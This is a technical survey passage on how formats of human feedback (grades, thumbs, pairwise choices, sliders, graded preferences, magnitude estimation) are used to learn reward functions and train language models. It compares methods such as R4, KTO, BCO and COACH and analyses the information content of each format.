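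White and colleagues first compared ratings with pairwise choices using simulated raters. On a walking task, ratings with five or six grades worked better than choices. On a task with a four-legged robot, two or three grades worked better than choices, but more grades lowered performance, possibly because of where the researchers had placed the grade boundaries. One of the researchers then trained a running robot with every scale from two to eight grades. Scales of three to seven grades worked better than scales of two or eight, but each result comes from only three runs.

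The human trials in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* involved 20 people, who each spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making pairwise choices, in random order. The ratings had only two grades, so each rating, like each choice, was a binary answer. Seven people trained a running robot, seven a swimming one, and six a one-legged robot that had to do a backflip. Ratings did about as well as choices or better in the first two tasks, and both formats produced backflips.

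People gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 choices. Each choice covered two clips, so they got through more clips when choosing, about 17 a minute. Whether the extra answers from rating matter depends on how much each answer contributes. Participants found choosing more demanding but liked the two formats equally. The trials had six or seven people per task, which was enough to show that a two-grade rating can compete with a choice, but too few to show reliably which is better.

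### Learning only the order of the grades

For a grade between two others, Q is highest near the middle of that grade's range. Fitting therefore pulls all clips with that grade towards the same predicted return, even if some were nearly good and others nearly poor. The ordered-category loss has the same tendency. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* avoids this with R4, a method that uses no grade boundaries.

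R4 repeatedly takes one clip from each grade, ranks these clips by predicted return, and minimises the average squared difference between rank and grade. Suppose a rater gave clip C a 0, clip B a 1 and clip A a 2, but the network ranks C lowest, then A, then B. The ranks of A and B are each off by one, so the loss is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers and give no useful gradient, so the method replaces them with a smooth approximation.

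If the grades contain no errors, a reward function minimizes the loss if and only if it ranks every higher-graded clip above every lower-graded one. The rater's true reward always meets this condition, whereas the earlier method can exclude it. With noisy grades, R4 can still recover the right order if better clips get higher grades on average. But the loss depends only on order, so it discards the absolute level that distinguishes ratings from choices. A developer therefore can't use the learned reward to judge whether the best clip is good enough.

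The researchers compared R4 with the earlier rating method and three pairwise methods on six simulated robot tasks, using simulated feedback. R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods in three tasks and reached higher final returns in four tasks. Every method received the same number of answers, so human raters would have to assess twice as many clips for the pairwise methods.

Eight people then graded clips from one or both of two tasks, each choosing how many grades to use, from 4 to 12. With 100 ratings per person, R4 reached an average return of 1,410 on a hopping task, against 724 for the earlier method. On a reaching task, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better, R4 averaged −27.7 and the earlier method −44.6. These results show that R4 makes better use of human grades than the earlier method. They don't show that grades are a better format than pairwise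 choices, which the study did not include.

### Thumbs as training data for language models

Language-model developers can use thumbs without fitting a separate reward model. The idea comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairwise choices. DPO defines the implied reward of answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a positive constant. An answer that has become more likely during training has a positive implied reward. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss.

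In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted this to single answers. They named the method after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO maximises σ(r − z) for a thumbs-up and σ(z − r) for a thumbs-down, with an adjustable weight for each. The reference point z is the average implied reward of the current model's own answers. Generating new answers to estimate z would be slow, so KTO pairs prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averages their implied rewards. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero.

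KTO uses the sigmoid σ itself, whereas the usual log loss uses its logarithm. If an answer with a thumbs-up has an implied reward 5 units below the reference point, the gradient is 0.99 with the log loss and 0.007 with KTO. KTO therefore nearly ignores answers that look mislabelled, but it may also ignore difficult examples the model needs to learn from.

The main experiments compared KTO with DPO on language models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers used datasets of pairwise choices and, for KTO, turned preferred answers into thumbs-up and rejected ones into thumbs-down. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO did as well as DPO or better at every size. In a further experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on another dataset, UltraFeedback, in the same way. These are its scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

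| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ instead of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO beat DPO even with half the answers, so it does not need both members of a pair. But the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels came from pairwise comparisons, not from users rating single answers. A good answer that lost to a better one counted as a thumbs-down, although a user who saw it alone might have approved of it. The method remains in use, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on its loss to train models that write code.

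Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, kept the log loss and treated thumbs as ordinary classification. Their method, BCO, gives a thumbs-up the loss −log σ(r − δ) and a thumbs-down the loss −log σ(δ − r), which is the boundary formula with δ as the boundary. They proved that if answer w has a thumbs-up and answer l to the same prompt a thumbs-down, then

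−log σ(r(w) − r(l)) < −log σ(r(w) − δ) − log σ(δ − r(l))

The left side is the DPO loss, so reducing the classification loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. With implied rewards of 2 and 0, the DPO loss is 0.13, and the bound is 0.82 if δ = 0 but 0.63 if δ = 1. The bound is closest to the DPO loss when δ is halfway between the two rewards. BCO therefore sets δ to the midpoint between the average reward of thumbs-up answers and the average reward of thumbs-down answers.

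Using one boundary for every prompt can introduce errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived that even a perfectly trained model's implied reward differs from the true reward by an amount that depends on the prompt. This amount cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, but not when one answer is compared with a fixed δ. The mix of prompts can also skew the classifier. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down from coding prompts. BCO corrects for this by weighting a thumbs-down more heavily on the kinds of prompt that usually get a thumbs-up.

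To test this, Jung and colleagues took answers with helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a thumbs-up. They trained a small model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trained model won 12.2% of the time with plain classification, 13.8% with the midpoint, 14.8% with the weighting and 16.2% with both. In another test on paired data about helpfulness and harmlessness, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. That conflicts with the results in the table above, so neither loss is clearly better for every model and dataset.

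### Correcting the reference point

The estimate of the midpoint can be wrong when one kind of feedback is much more common. Suppose answers with a thumbs-up have an average implied reward of 1 and answers with a thumbs-down have −1. The midpoint is 0, but a batch with three times as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up has an overall average of −0.5. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, argue that BCO's estimate drifts toward the more common kind because it averages the whole batch together. Their method, C-BPO, keeps a separate running average for each kind of feedback and takes the midpoint of the two, so the ratio doesn't shift the estimate.

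C-BPO trains a model to imitate an individual user's writing. It treats the user's own texts as thumbs-up and other people's texts as thumbs-down, although nobody disapproved of those texts. Many features of good writing appear in both groups, so treating other people's texts as purely bad would train the model to avoid those features. C-BPO therefore subtracts an estimate of this overlap from the thumbs-down loss.

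On news headlines, C-BPO scored 0.215 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference. BCO scored 0.197, KTO 0.191, and ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own texts 0.203. C-BPO also had the highest ROUGE-1 score on the other four tasks. These tests used equal numbers of the user's texts and other people's, so they provide little evidence about the new reference point. In a separate test with 1.5 times as many texts from other people and little of the user's own writing, C-BPO without the separate averages scored below ordinary fine-tuning, and adding them largely removed the problem.

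## Contextual scores: numbers that depend on what is shown beside the item

A rater gives a contextual score by comparing an item with something else on the screen, whereas a grade depends on the rater's private standard. Some interfaces show a second item and ask the rater to position a slider or choose a phrase such as "slightly better". Others give a reference item a fixed value, ask the rater to score a whole set together, or use a price for comparison, as in questions about willingness to pay.

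In a looser sense, a score is contextual if it depends on a stated criterion or on the current situation. A restaurant description can be fluent and still leave out the price, so it needs separate scores for naturalness and informativeness. When people train a program as it acts, their score for an action depends on how the program has been behaving.

### A slider between two items

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, asked people to compare two robot movements by moving a slider towards the better one. In their model, a rater who makes no errors gives the answer

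ψ = (u(P) − u(Q)) / s, cut off at −1 and +1

where s is the saturation level, the gap in utility at which the rater pushes the slider all the way to one end. With s = 2, the three summaries give 0.25 for A against B, 0.75 for B against C and 1 for A against C. A summary far worse than C would also give 1 against A. A second rater with the same utilities but s = 4 would answer 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5, so the same slider position can mean different gaps for different people. The method therefore estimates each rater's saturation level along with the utilities.

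Real answers contain errors, and a slider has a limited number of positions. The recorded answer is

μ = round(ψ + ν), where ν is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

and the rounding goes to the nearest position between −1 and +1. With steps of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the answer for A against B falls between 0.1 and 0.4 about 95% of the time. With σ = 0.35, the rater leaves the slider on B's side about 20% of the time. If the step size is 1, only −1, 0 and +1 remain, and the slider becomes a three-option choice with "about equal" in the middle.

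Without noise, a slider answer gives the developer more information than a choice. If a rater chooses A over B, the developer learns only that u(A) − u(B) > 0, which any positive gap satisfies. A slider answer of 0.25 gives an equation, u(A) − u(B) = 0.25s. An answer of 0.75 for B against C gives u(B) − u(C) = 0.75s, so the second gap is three times the first. A saturated answer for A against C gives only an inequality, u(A) − u(C) ≥ s, but this is still stricter than the inequality from a choice.

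Wilde and colleagues assumed that utility is a weighted sum of a movement's features, such as its speed and height. Each choice then rules out the weights on one side of a plane, whereas each unsaturated slider answer confines them to a plane. With ten features, ten independent such slider answers would determine the weights and the saturation level up to a common scale. In practice a developer needs more, because a noisy answer shows only that the weights probably lie near a plane.

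### What the slider studies found

The researchers first simulated a car whose driving style depends on ten features. They drew 71 sets of preferences at random and combined each with four saturation levels, making 284 simulated raters, all with σ = 0.1. They compared the slider with the three-option choice, using the same noise model for both. The three-option choice treats any gap below half the saturation level as roughly a tie, so it would nearly always record A and B as equal. A strict two-way choice did slightly worse than this crude baseline.

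After 20 questions selected for their expected information, the similarity between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three options, where 1 is a perfect match. (The paper's appendix gives 0.90 and 0.79.) With random questions, the similarities were 0.75 and 0.64. The slider improved the car's behaviour less than it improved the weights. With the selected questions, the best route under the learned weights earned the maximum reward with the slider and 97% of it with the three options.

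With σ = 0.3, both formats did worse. The slider still recovered the weights better, but its advantage in predicting answers to new questions almost disappeared, partly because the measure of prediction penalizes errors only slightly when answers vary widely.

In two later studies with people, a robot had to bring a customer a drink. Participants answered ten questions in each format, then ten random slider questions as a test. In the first study, 18 people answered random questions, and the average log-likelihood on the test was −36.2 with the slider data and −51.2 with the three-option data (higher is better). In the second, 14 people answered questions chosen to be informative, and the averages were −28.8 with the slider data and −46.0 with the three-option data.

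Because a test made of slider questions might favour training on slider answers, the researchers reanalysed the first study with a test that mixed the two formats. The slider still did significantly better. But participants did not clearly prefer the resulting movements. With random questions, they rated the movement learned from the slider 3.6 on a five-point scale and the one learned from three options 3.9. With selected questions, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2. Neither difference was statistically significant. The task was so simple that ten questions may have been enough to learn a good movement with either format.

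Participants also rated the three-option choice as easier than the slider, at 4.5 against 3.8 in the first study and 4.6 against 3.6 in the second. They did not find the slider more expressive. A pilot with three people had suggested a noise level of σ = 0.35 for human raters, well above the 0.1 used in the main simulations. Wilde and colleagues take this as a sign that their Gaussian model may be inaccurate. The low-noise simulations therefore probably overstate the slider's benefit with real people.

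### Turning "slightly better" into a loss

Language-model developers usually offer raters a few labelled steps instead of a slider, and often don't use all the information in the answers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 collected four degrees of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

Developers who do use the degrees have mostly modified the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such modifications. The developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin m from the gap d between winner and loser, with a larger margin for a stronger preference. The creators of the HelpSteer2 dataset multiplied the loss by a weight w. Others replaced the label "first item won" with a probability p that it won. The table shows how strongly each loss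 pushes the two utilities apart when the estimates for the running example are already correct.

| Loss | Formula | A "slightly better" than B (d = 0.5) | A "significantly better" than C (d = 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −log σ(d) | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Margin, m = 1 or 3 | −log σ(d − m) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Weight, w = 1 or 3 | −w · log σ(d) | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Soft label, p = 0.75 or 0.95 | −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d) | 0.13 | 0.07 |

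The first three losses never stop pushing the two utilities apart, but the soft label stops when their gap d satisfies σ(d) = p, which is at 1.10 for p = 0.75 and 2.94 for p = 0.95. The developer picks the numbers in all three modified losses. Afsharrad and colleagues object that these numbers are not based on a model of how people assign grades, and that the developer has to retune them whenever the scale changes.

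Liu and colleagues interpret the soft label as an estimate of the share of the population that would prefer the first item. A grade of "slightly better" then means 75%, and they suggest telling raters exactly that. They assume only that grades are unbiased, meaning that the average grade for a given pair equals the true share.

Under this assumption, finer scales reduce variance. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, a two-way label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. A label that also allows 0.5 can keep the average at 0.8 by being 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which lowers the variance to 0.06. With steps of 0.25, the label can be 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, which lowers it to 0.01. The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so all three scales have the same average loss, but the loss varies less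 with finer labels. Liu and colleagues used this to prove that Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of functions fits random noise, is never higher with unbiased graded labels than with two-way labels.

They tested the idea on two small language models and measured accuracy on RewardBench, whose examples differ from the training data:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
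|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. On examples like the training data, all four kinds of label scored within about half a percentage point of each other for each model. The researchers drew the labels from a larger reward model in a way that made them unbiased. Human ratings may be biased. If people say "slightly better" when the true share is 60%, training still pushes the score gap toward 1.10 instead of the correct 0.41.

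Liu and colleagues also varied the proportion of ties while keeping the number of examples fixed. With 50% ties, accuracy on familiar data rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 95.3% for Gemma, but accuracy on RewardBench fell slightly for both. Training on ties alone failed, as expected, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

### Learning the boundaries between degrees of preference

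Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing numbers for the degrees by estimating them from the answers. They apply the ordered-category model for single grades to the gap d between two items:

P(grade above k) = σ(d − b(k))

where b(k) is now the size of gap at which the rater moves from one degree of preference to the next. With boundaries at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the probabilities are:

| Pair | Much worse | Slightly worse | About equal | Slightly better | Much better |
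|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| A against C | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

With only the two inner boundaries, this is the model for ties described earlier, and it gives the same 23% and 11%. If raters would give mirror-image answers when the items swap places, the boundaries must be symmetric around zero, which halves the number of boundaries to learn. Training needs a penalty on large boundaries, because without one, a model that puts every training pair in the right range can always lower its loss by scaling up all its utilities and boundaries by the same factor.

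The researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets with seven degrees of preference, and tested them on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric boundaries beat the best of the three hand-tuned losses in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Its largest gain was on RewardBench, where it scored 84.3% against 80.2% with a Llama model, but with a Zephyr model trained on the same data it scored 76.8% against 80.7%. For ranking answers, learned boundaries are therefore about as good as a well-chosen heuristic, and the developer doesn't have to find out which heuristic suits the dataset.

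Learned boundaries have a clearer advantage in predicting how strongly a rater will prefer one answer. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact degree 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Training with the older losses and fitting boundaries afterwards achieved at best 16.1% and 48.7%. Learned boundaries can also compensate for some consistent errors. Moving every training label one step up or down at random left the RewardBench score between 80.8% and 84.6%.

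Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their method made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for plain Bradley–Terry, and that the average size of an error fell by 87%. The size of an error is how much higher the model scores the worse answer. The penalty on boundaries limits the scale of the utilities, which plain Bradley–Terry does not, so some of the 87% may come from a change of scale. The number of errors does not depend on the scale.

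### Scores against a fixed reference

In magnitude estimation, a technique from psychophysics, the rater compares every item with the same reference, which has a set value. A rater who finds an item twice as good doubles the value, and one who finds it half as good halves it. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) calls the reference a "modulus" and notes that researchers usually analyse the scores on a logarithmic scale. One way to connect them to utilities is

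log(score / reference value) = u(item) − u(reference)

If B is the reference and has the value 100, A scores 165 and C scores 22. Taking the logarithm of each score makes doubling and halving equal steps. Without it, scores of 200 and 50 would average 125, even though one rater judged the item twice as good as the reference and the other judged it half as good. The scale also has no upper limit, so scores don't pile up at the maximum as they do on a slider.

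In some versions of magnitude estimation, raters choose what number to give the reference item. Someone who gives the reference 10 and another item 20 expresses the same ratio as someone who gives them 100 and 200, so dividing by the reference value puts both raters on the same scale. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) describes a test of magnitude estimation on search results, in which the combined scores agreed closely with earlier judgements on coarse scales. Ranking search systems by the combined scores gave a rank correlation of 0.677 with the official ranking, meaning the two rankings put about 84% of pairs of systems in the same order.

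*RankME* (2018) adds a set of items to the reference. Raters see the outputs of several systems for the same input and score all of them against the reference, so each score also reflects a comparison with the other outputs. The researchers tested this on three systems that write restaurant descriptions from a list of facts. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 outputs per system, using a six-point scale, plain magnitude estimation or RankME. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was as follows (1 is perfect, and values near 0 mean no agreement):

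| Criterion | Asked | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | separately | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality | separately | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | separately | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Naturalness | together | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Quality | together | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | together | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

RankME did best when raters judged one criterion per task. When they judged informativeness, naturalness and quality together, agreement on naturalness and quality was poor in every format, and the six-point scale was the most reliable for informativeness. Asking about each criterion separately raised RankME's agreement on overall quality from 0.10 to 0.68, a larger change than any switch of format produced. A developer who changes the scale but still asks about several criteria at once may therefore gain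 little.

RankME was the only format to separate all three systems clearly on quality. But the researchers got the same rankings when they reduced its scores to wins, losses and ties and fed them to TrueSkill, a method for rating game players. Ranking the three systems therefore didn't require the size of the scores, though it could still matter to an optimiser that needs the gaps between scores. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) later used RankME to compare 20 systems and a baseline.

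### Agreement can come from the anchor

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four formats for judging the readability and coherence of replies that three chatbots wrote in 50 Reddit conversations. Forty crowd workers used each format. One group used a six-point Likert scale. A second gave scores from 0 to 999, with a human-written reply fixed at 100. A third did the same, except that an automatic measure set the value of the human reply in each conversation. The fourth ranked the replies from best to worst, which the researchers call best-worst scaling.

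They calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation. When one rater gives systematically higher scores than another, the consistency version ignores the difference, while the absolute agreement version counts it as disagreement.

| Format | Readability: consistency | Readability: agreement | Coherence: consistency | Coherence: agreement | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 33 |
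| Reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 42.8 |
| Reference with a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 43 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32.5 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that Likert scales are the least reliable and continuous scales the most. This may be because raters put the boundaries between Likert grades in different places, which would explain why agreement on readability is well below consistency on that scale. A reference with a known value removes that source of disagreement. The consistency measure ignores it, and by that measure the Likert scale does as well as best-worst scaling on readability and slightly better on coherence. The format with the reference fixed at 100 still leads on both criteria, although its result for readability was not statistically significant. It also took about 30% longer than the Likert scale.

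High agreement does not prove that the scores are accurate. The correlation between readability and coherence was 0.10 on the Likert scale but 0.79 with the fixed reference and 0.77 with the calculated one. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on a number just seen. Raters who keep both scores close to the number on the screen will agree with each other but distinguish readability from coherence less well. The study had no independent standard for checking the scores, because the automatic measures of readability and coherence correlated poorly with human judgement in all four formats.

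### When the learner's own behaviour is the reference

People can score behaviour against a comparison that the interface doesn't show. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise). For the first two rounds, each dog followed a script that made it bad (it crossed the forbidden squares), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted path). In the third round, every dog was scripted to take the detour.

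The first step of that round was the same for everyone, but workers who had seen a bad dog gave it an average of +9.8. Those who had seen an alright dog gave −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave −10.8. The researchers model such feedback with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the program takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the expected total if it behaves as usual from the start. In the running example, writing B would earn the program +1.5 if it usually writes summaries like C, but −0.5 once it usually writes summaries like A.

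The experiment supports the change from praise to punishment, but not the exact formula. Workers punished an alright dog for taking its usual detour, even though the detour had an advantage of zero. On average, they punished it more heavily than a good dog that had become worse. Perhaps they also compared the dog's path with the ideal one.

An algorithm that treats this feedback as a fixed reward can go wrong. Trainers tend to praise good behaviour less once it has become normal, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case in which an earlier algorithm, TAMER, could then unlearn what it had been taught. Their own algorithm, COACH, uses each score f to adjust the program's parameters θ directly:

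Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action and α is the learning rate. A positive score makes the action more likely, and a score near zero leaves the program as it is. If the scores equal the advantage, this is a standard policy-gradient update, because subtracting V(s) does not change its average direction, and the method converges to a local optimum. The researchers used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence under advantage feedback for a variant that also credits earlier actions with later scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies the same update to deep networks with scores of only −1, 0 and +1, so it uses the direction of the feedback but not its size.

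COACH changes the program without fitting a utility function. A developer who wants to learn an objective from such scores has to record which version of the program each score refers to. Averaging the two scores for B would give +0.5, which is wrong for both versions. If the model instead treats each score as B's utility minus a baseline for that version, with baselines of 0 for the early program and 2.0 for the later one, both scores give B a utility of 1.5.

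## How much one answer tells the learner

The number of possible answers limits how much information a single answer can give the learner. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A pairwise choice carries at most 1 bit, a grade on a five-point scale at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits. By that count, one score can carry as much information as nearly seven choices, but noise removes much of the advantage.

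Suppose the true scores of a set of items have a standard deviation of 20 points, and so do the rater's errors. If both follow bell curves, one score gives the learner

½ · log₂(1 + variance of true scores / variance of errors) = 0.5 bits

A more careful rater, whose errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, would give 2.0 bits, still less than a third of the limit.

Noise reduces the information in choices too. Suppose the learner knows that one summary has a utility of 2.0 and another a utility of 0, but not which is which. The rater picks the better one 88% of the time, so a choice gives the learner 0.47 bits. Grading one of the two as poor, fair or good gives 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.58, and grading both gives 0.33. The choice gives the most information here even though it has the smallest capacity, but this assumes, as the earlier examples did, that a single grade is as noisy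 as a comparison of two items. If the utilities differed by 0.5 instead of 2.0, the choice would give only 0.04 bits.

### How sharply an answer measures a gap

Bits suit a question such as which of two summaries is better. A learner that also needs the size of the gap d between them can use Fisher information, which measures how sharply one answer pins down an unknown number:

I(d) = average of (∂ log P(answer) / ∂d)²

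For a Bradley–Terry choice, the derivative is 1 − p if the first item wins and −p if it loses, where p is the probability that it wins. Averaging the squares gives

I(d) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

With n independent answers, any unbiased estimate of the gap d has a variance of at least 1 / (n · I(d)). For a hundred choices between two equal items, the standard deviation is therefore at least 0.2. For the same number of choices at a gap of 4, it is at least 0.75.

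If the rater instead states the gap as a number, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the Fisher information is 1/s², whatever the size of the gap. The last column of the table gives the value of s at which such a number and a choice are equally informative.

| Gap in utility | Chance of choosing the better item | Fisher information in a choice | Equivalent noise s in a scored gap |
|---|---|---|---|
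| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 7.5 |

When two items are equally good, scoring the gap between them gives the learner more information than choosing between them only if the score's noise is below 2. When the gap is 4, a score with a noise of 7 is still more informative than a choice, even though its typical error is larger than the gap.

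A choice at a gap of 2 gives more bits about which item is better than a choice at a gap of 0.5, but less Fisher information about the size of the gap. A few answers about an unequal pair show which item is better, but further answers about that pair reveal little about how much better it is.

Graded comparisons fall between choices and exact numbers. If the rater's impression of the gap has logistic noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a report of the exact impression would have a Fisher information of 1/3. Sorting the impression into grades with known boundaries leaves

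I = (1 − Σ P(k)³) / 3

where P(k) is the probability of grade k. With two grades and a boundary at zero, this reduces to p(1 − p). The five degrees from "much worse" to "much better" in the earlier example give 0.319 at a gap of 0, 0.250 at a gap of 2 and 0.070 at a gap of 4. For equal items, a choice thus keeps 75% of the information in the impression and the five-step scale keeps 96%, so a still finer scale would add almost nothing. At a gap of 4, a choice keeps 5% and the five steps keep 21%.

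### When the rater cannot see the difference

These figures assume that the rater's accuracy is the same for every question. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives each question its own accuracy β, which depends on how much attention the rater can pay to the relevant difference. The Fisher information in a choice is then

I(d) = β² · p(1 − p), which is at most β²/4

If one of two chatbot answers contains a serious error that takes ten minutes to find, raters who have one minute may split evenly between the two. Each choice is then as uncertain as a coin toss and has one bit of entropy, but it gives the learner almost no information about quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the even split would be evidence that the answers are equally good.

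Inattention also raises the number of answers needed. Suppose a learner is given the gap between two items, 0.5, and must identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, any method needs at least 14 answers when β = 1 and at least 53 when β = 0.5. A simple majority vote needs about 43 answers even at β = 1. Halving the rater's attention roughly quadruples the minimum, so a few careful answers can be more informative than many hasty ones.

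### Two separate scores

A rater who scores two items separately makes two errors. If the errors are independent and each has variance v, the difference between the scores has variance 2v. If scoring the gap directly gives an error with a standard deviation of 2, separate scores match that precision when each has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

Grades combine in a similar way. The variance of an estimated gap is the sum of the variances for the two items, so

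1 / I(gap) = 1 / I(first item) + 1 / I(second item)

On the three-step scale, grading A and C once each gives a Fisher information of 0.128 about the gap between them, slightly more than the 0.105 from one choice. Two excellent summaries with utilities of 4 and 6 are just as far apart, but both lie well above the top boundary, so grading each once gives only 0.012. One choice between them still gives 0.105, nearly nine times as much.

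A fair test of separate scores against pairwise choices has to cover a whole set of items, because looking at only one pair undervalues the scores. A score for A helps to compare A with every other item, whereas a choice between A and C directly compares only those two.

### Scores against choices across many items

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, made this comparison for m items and n answers. In one case, raters score every item equally often, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σc. In the other, they compare every pair equally often, and the noise in each comparison has standard deviation σo. The utilities average zero and lie between −B and B. For each format, the researchers studied the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the set of utilities that is hardest for it. When n is large enough, the average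 squared error per item is

scores: σc² · m/n

choices: between 0.0008κ · σo² · m/n and (5/κ²) · σo² · m/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σo) · (1 − Φ(2B/σo)) is the chance of a right answer times the chance of a wrong one for the most unequal pair allowed.

Both errors are proportional to m/n, so doubling the number of answers (n) halves the error in either format, and doubling the number of items (m) doubles it. The format that is more accurate with 10,000 answers will therefore still be more accurate with a million, even though a choice has only two possible outcomes and a score can be any number. Which format is more accurate depends on the two noise levels and the range of utilities. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended the bounds for choices to a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

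A simulation by Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, fits this result. They estimated the utilities of 100 items from numeric ratings, numeric comparisons or an equal mix, counting each answer equally toward the budget. As the budget grew from 10 answers to 100,000, all three approaches had similar accuracy, with comparisons slightly ahead. Because the comparisons were numeric, the simulation did not test two-way choices.

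The 2014 bounds are too loose to show whether choices or scores are better in most practical cases. The upper bound for choices is 6,250/κ³ times the lower one, and κ is at most 1/4, so the two differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Even in the most favourable case, the theorem guarantees an advantage for choices only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores, and for scores only if their noise is less than about a seventieth of the noise in choices.

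For very large samples, adding up the Fisher information gives a much narrower range than the theorem does. When B = σo, a rater picks the better item in the most unequal pair 98% of the time. The theorem then puts the constant for choices between 0.00002 and 10,000, while the large-sample calculation puts it between about 0.79 and 3.8. With the narrower range, choices do better than scores if the noise in scores is more than about twice the noise in choices, and scores do better if their noise is less than about 0.9 times the noise in choices.

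The range of utilities matters because choices between very unequal options are nearly useless for measuring the gap between them. Shah and colleagues proved in 2015 that the error from choices can grow without limit if the range is unbounded. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021), a later analysis of the Bradley–Terry model, gives an upper bound for randomly chosen pairs that is still e^(2B) times an earlier lower bound, or about 55 times when B = 2.

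*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) considers items spread along a line, so that adding items extends the range. If raters score differences with Gaussian noise, a comparison with a distant opponent helps place an item as much as any other. If they make Bradley–Terry choices, only nearby opponents help. With 1,000 items spaced 0.1 apart, on the order of ten of each item's 999 opponents are then useful. The equal rates for scores and choices therefore hold only when the range stays fixed as the number of items grows.

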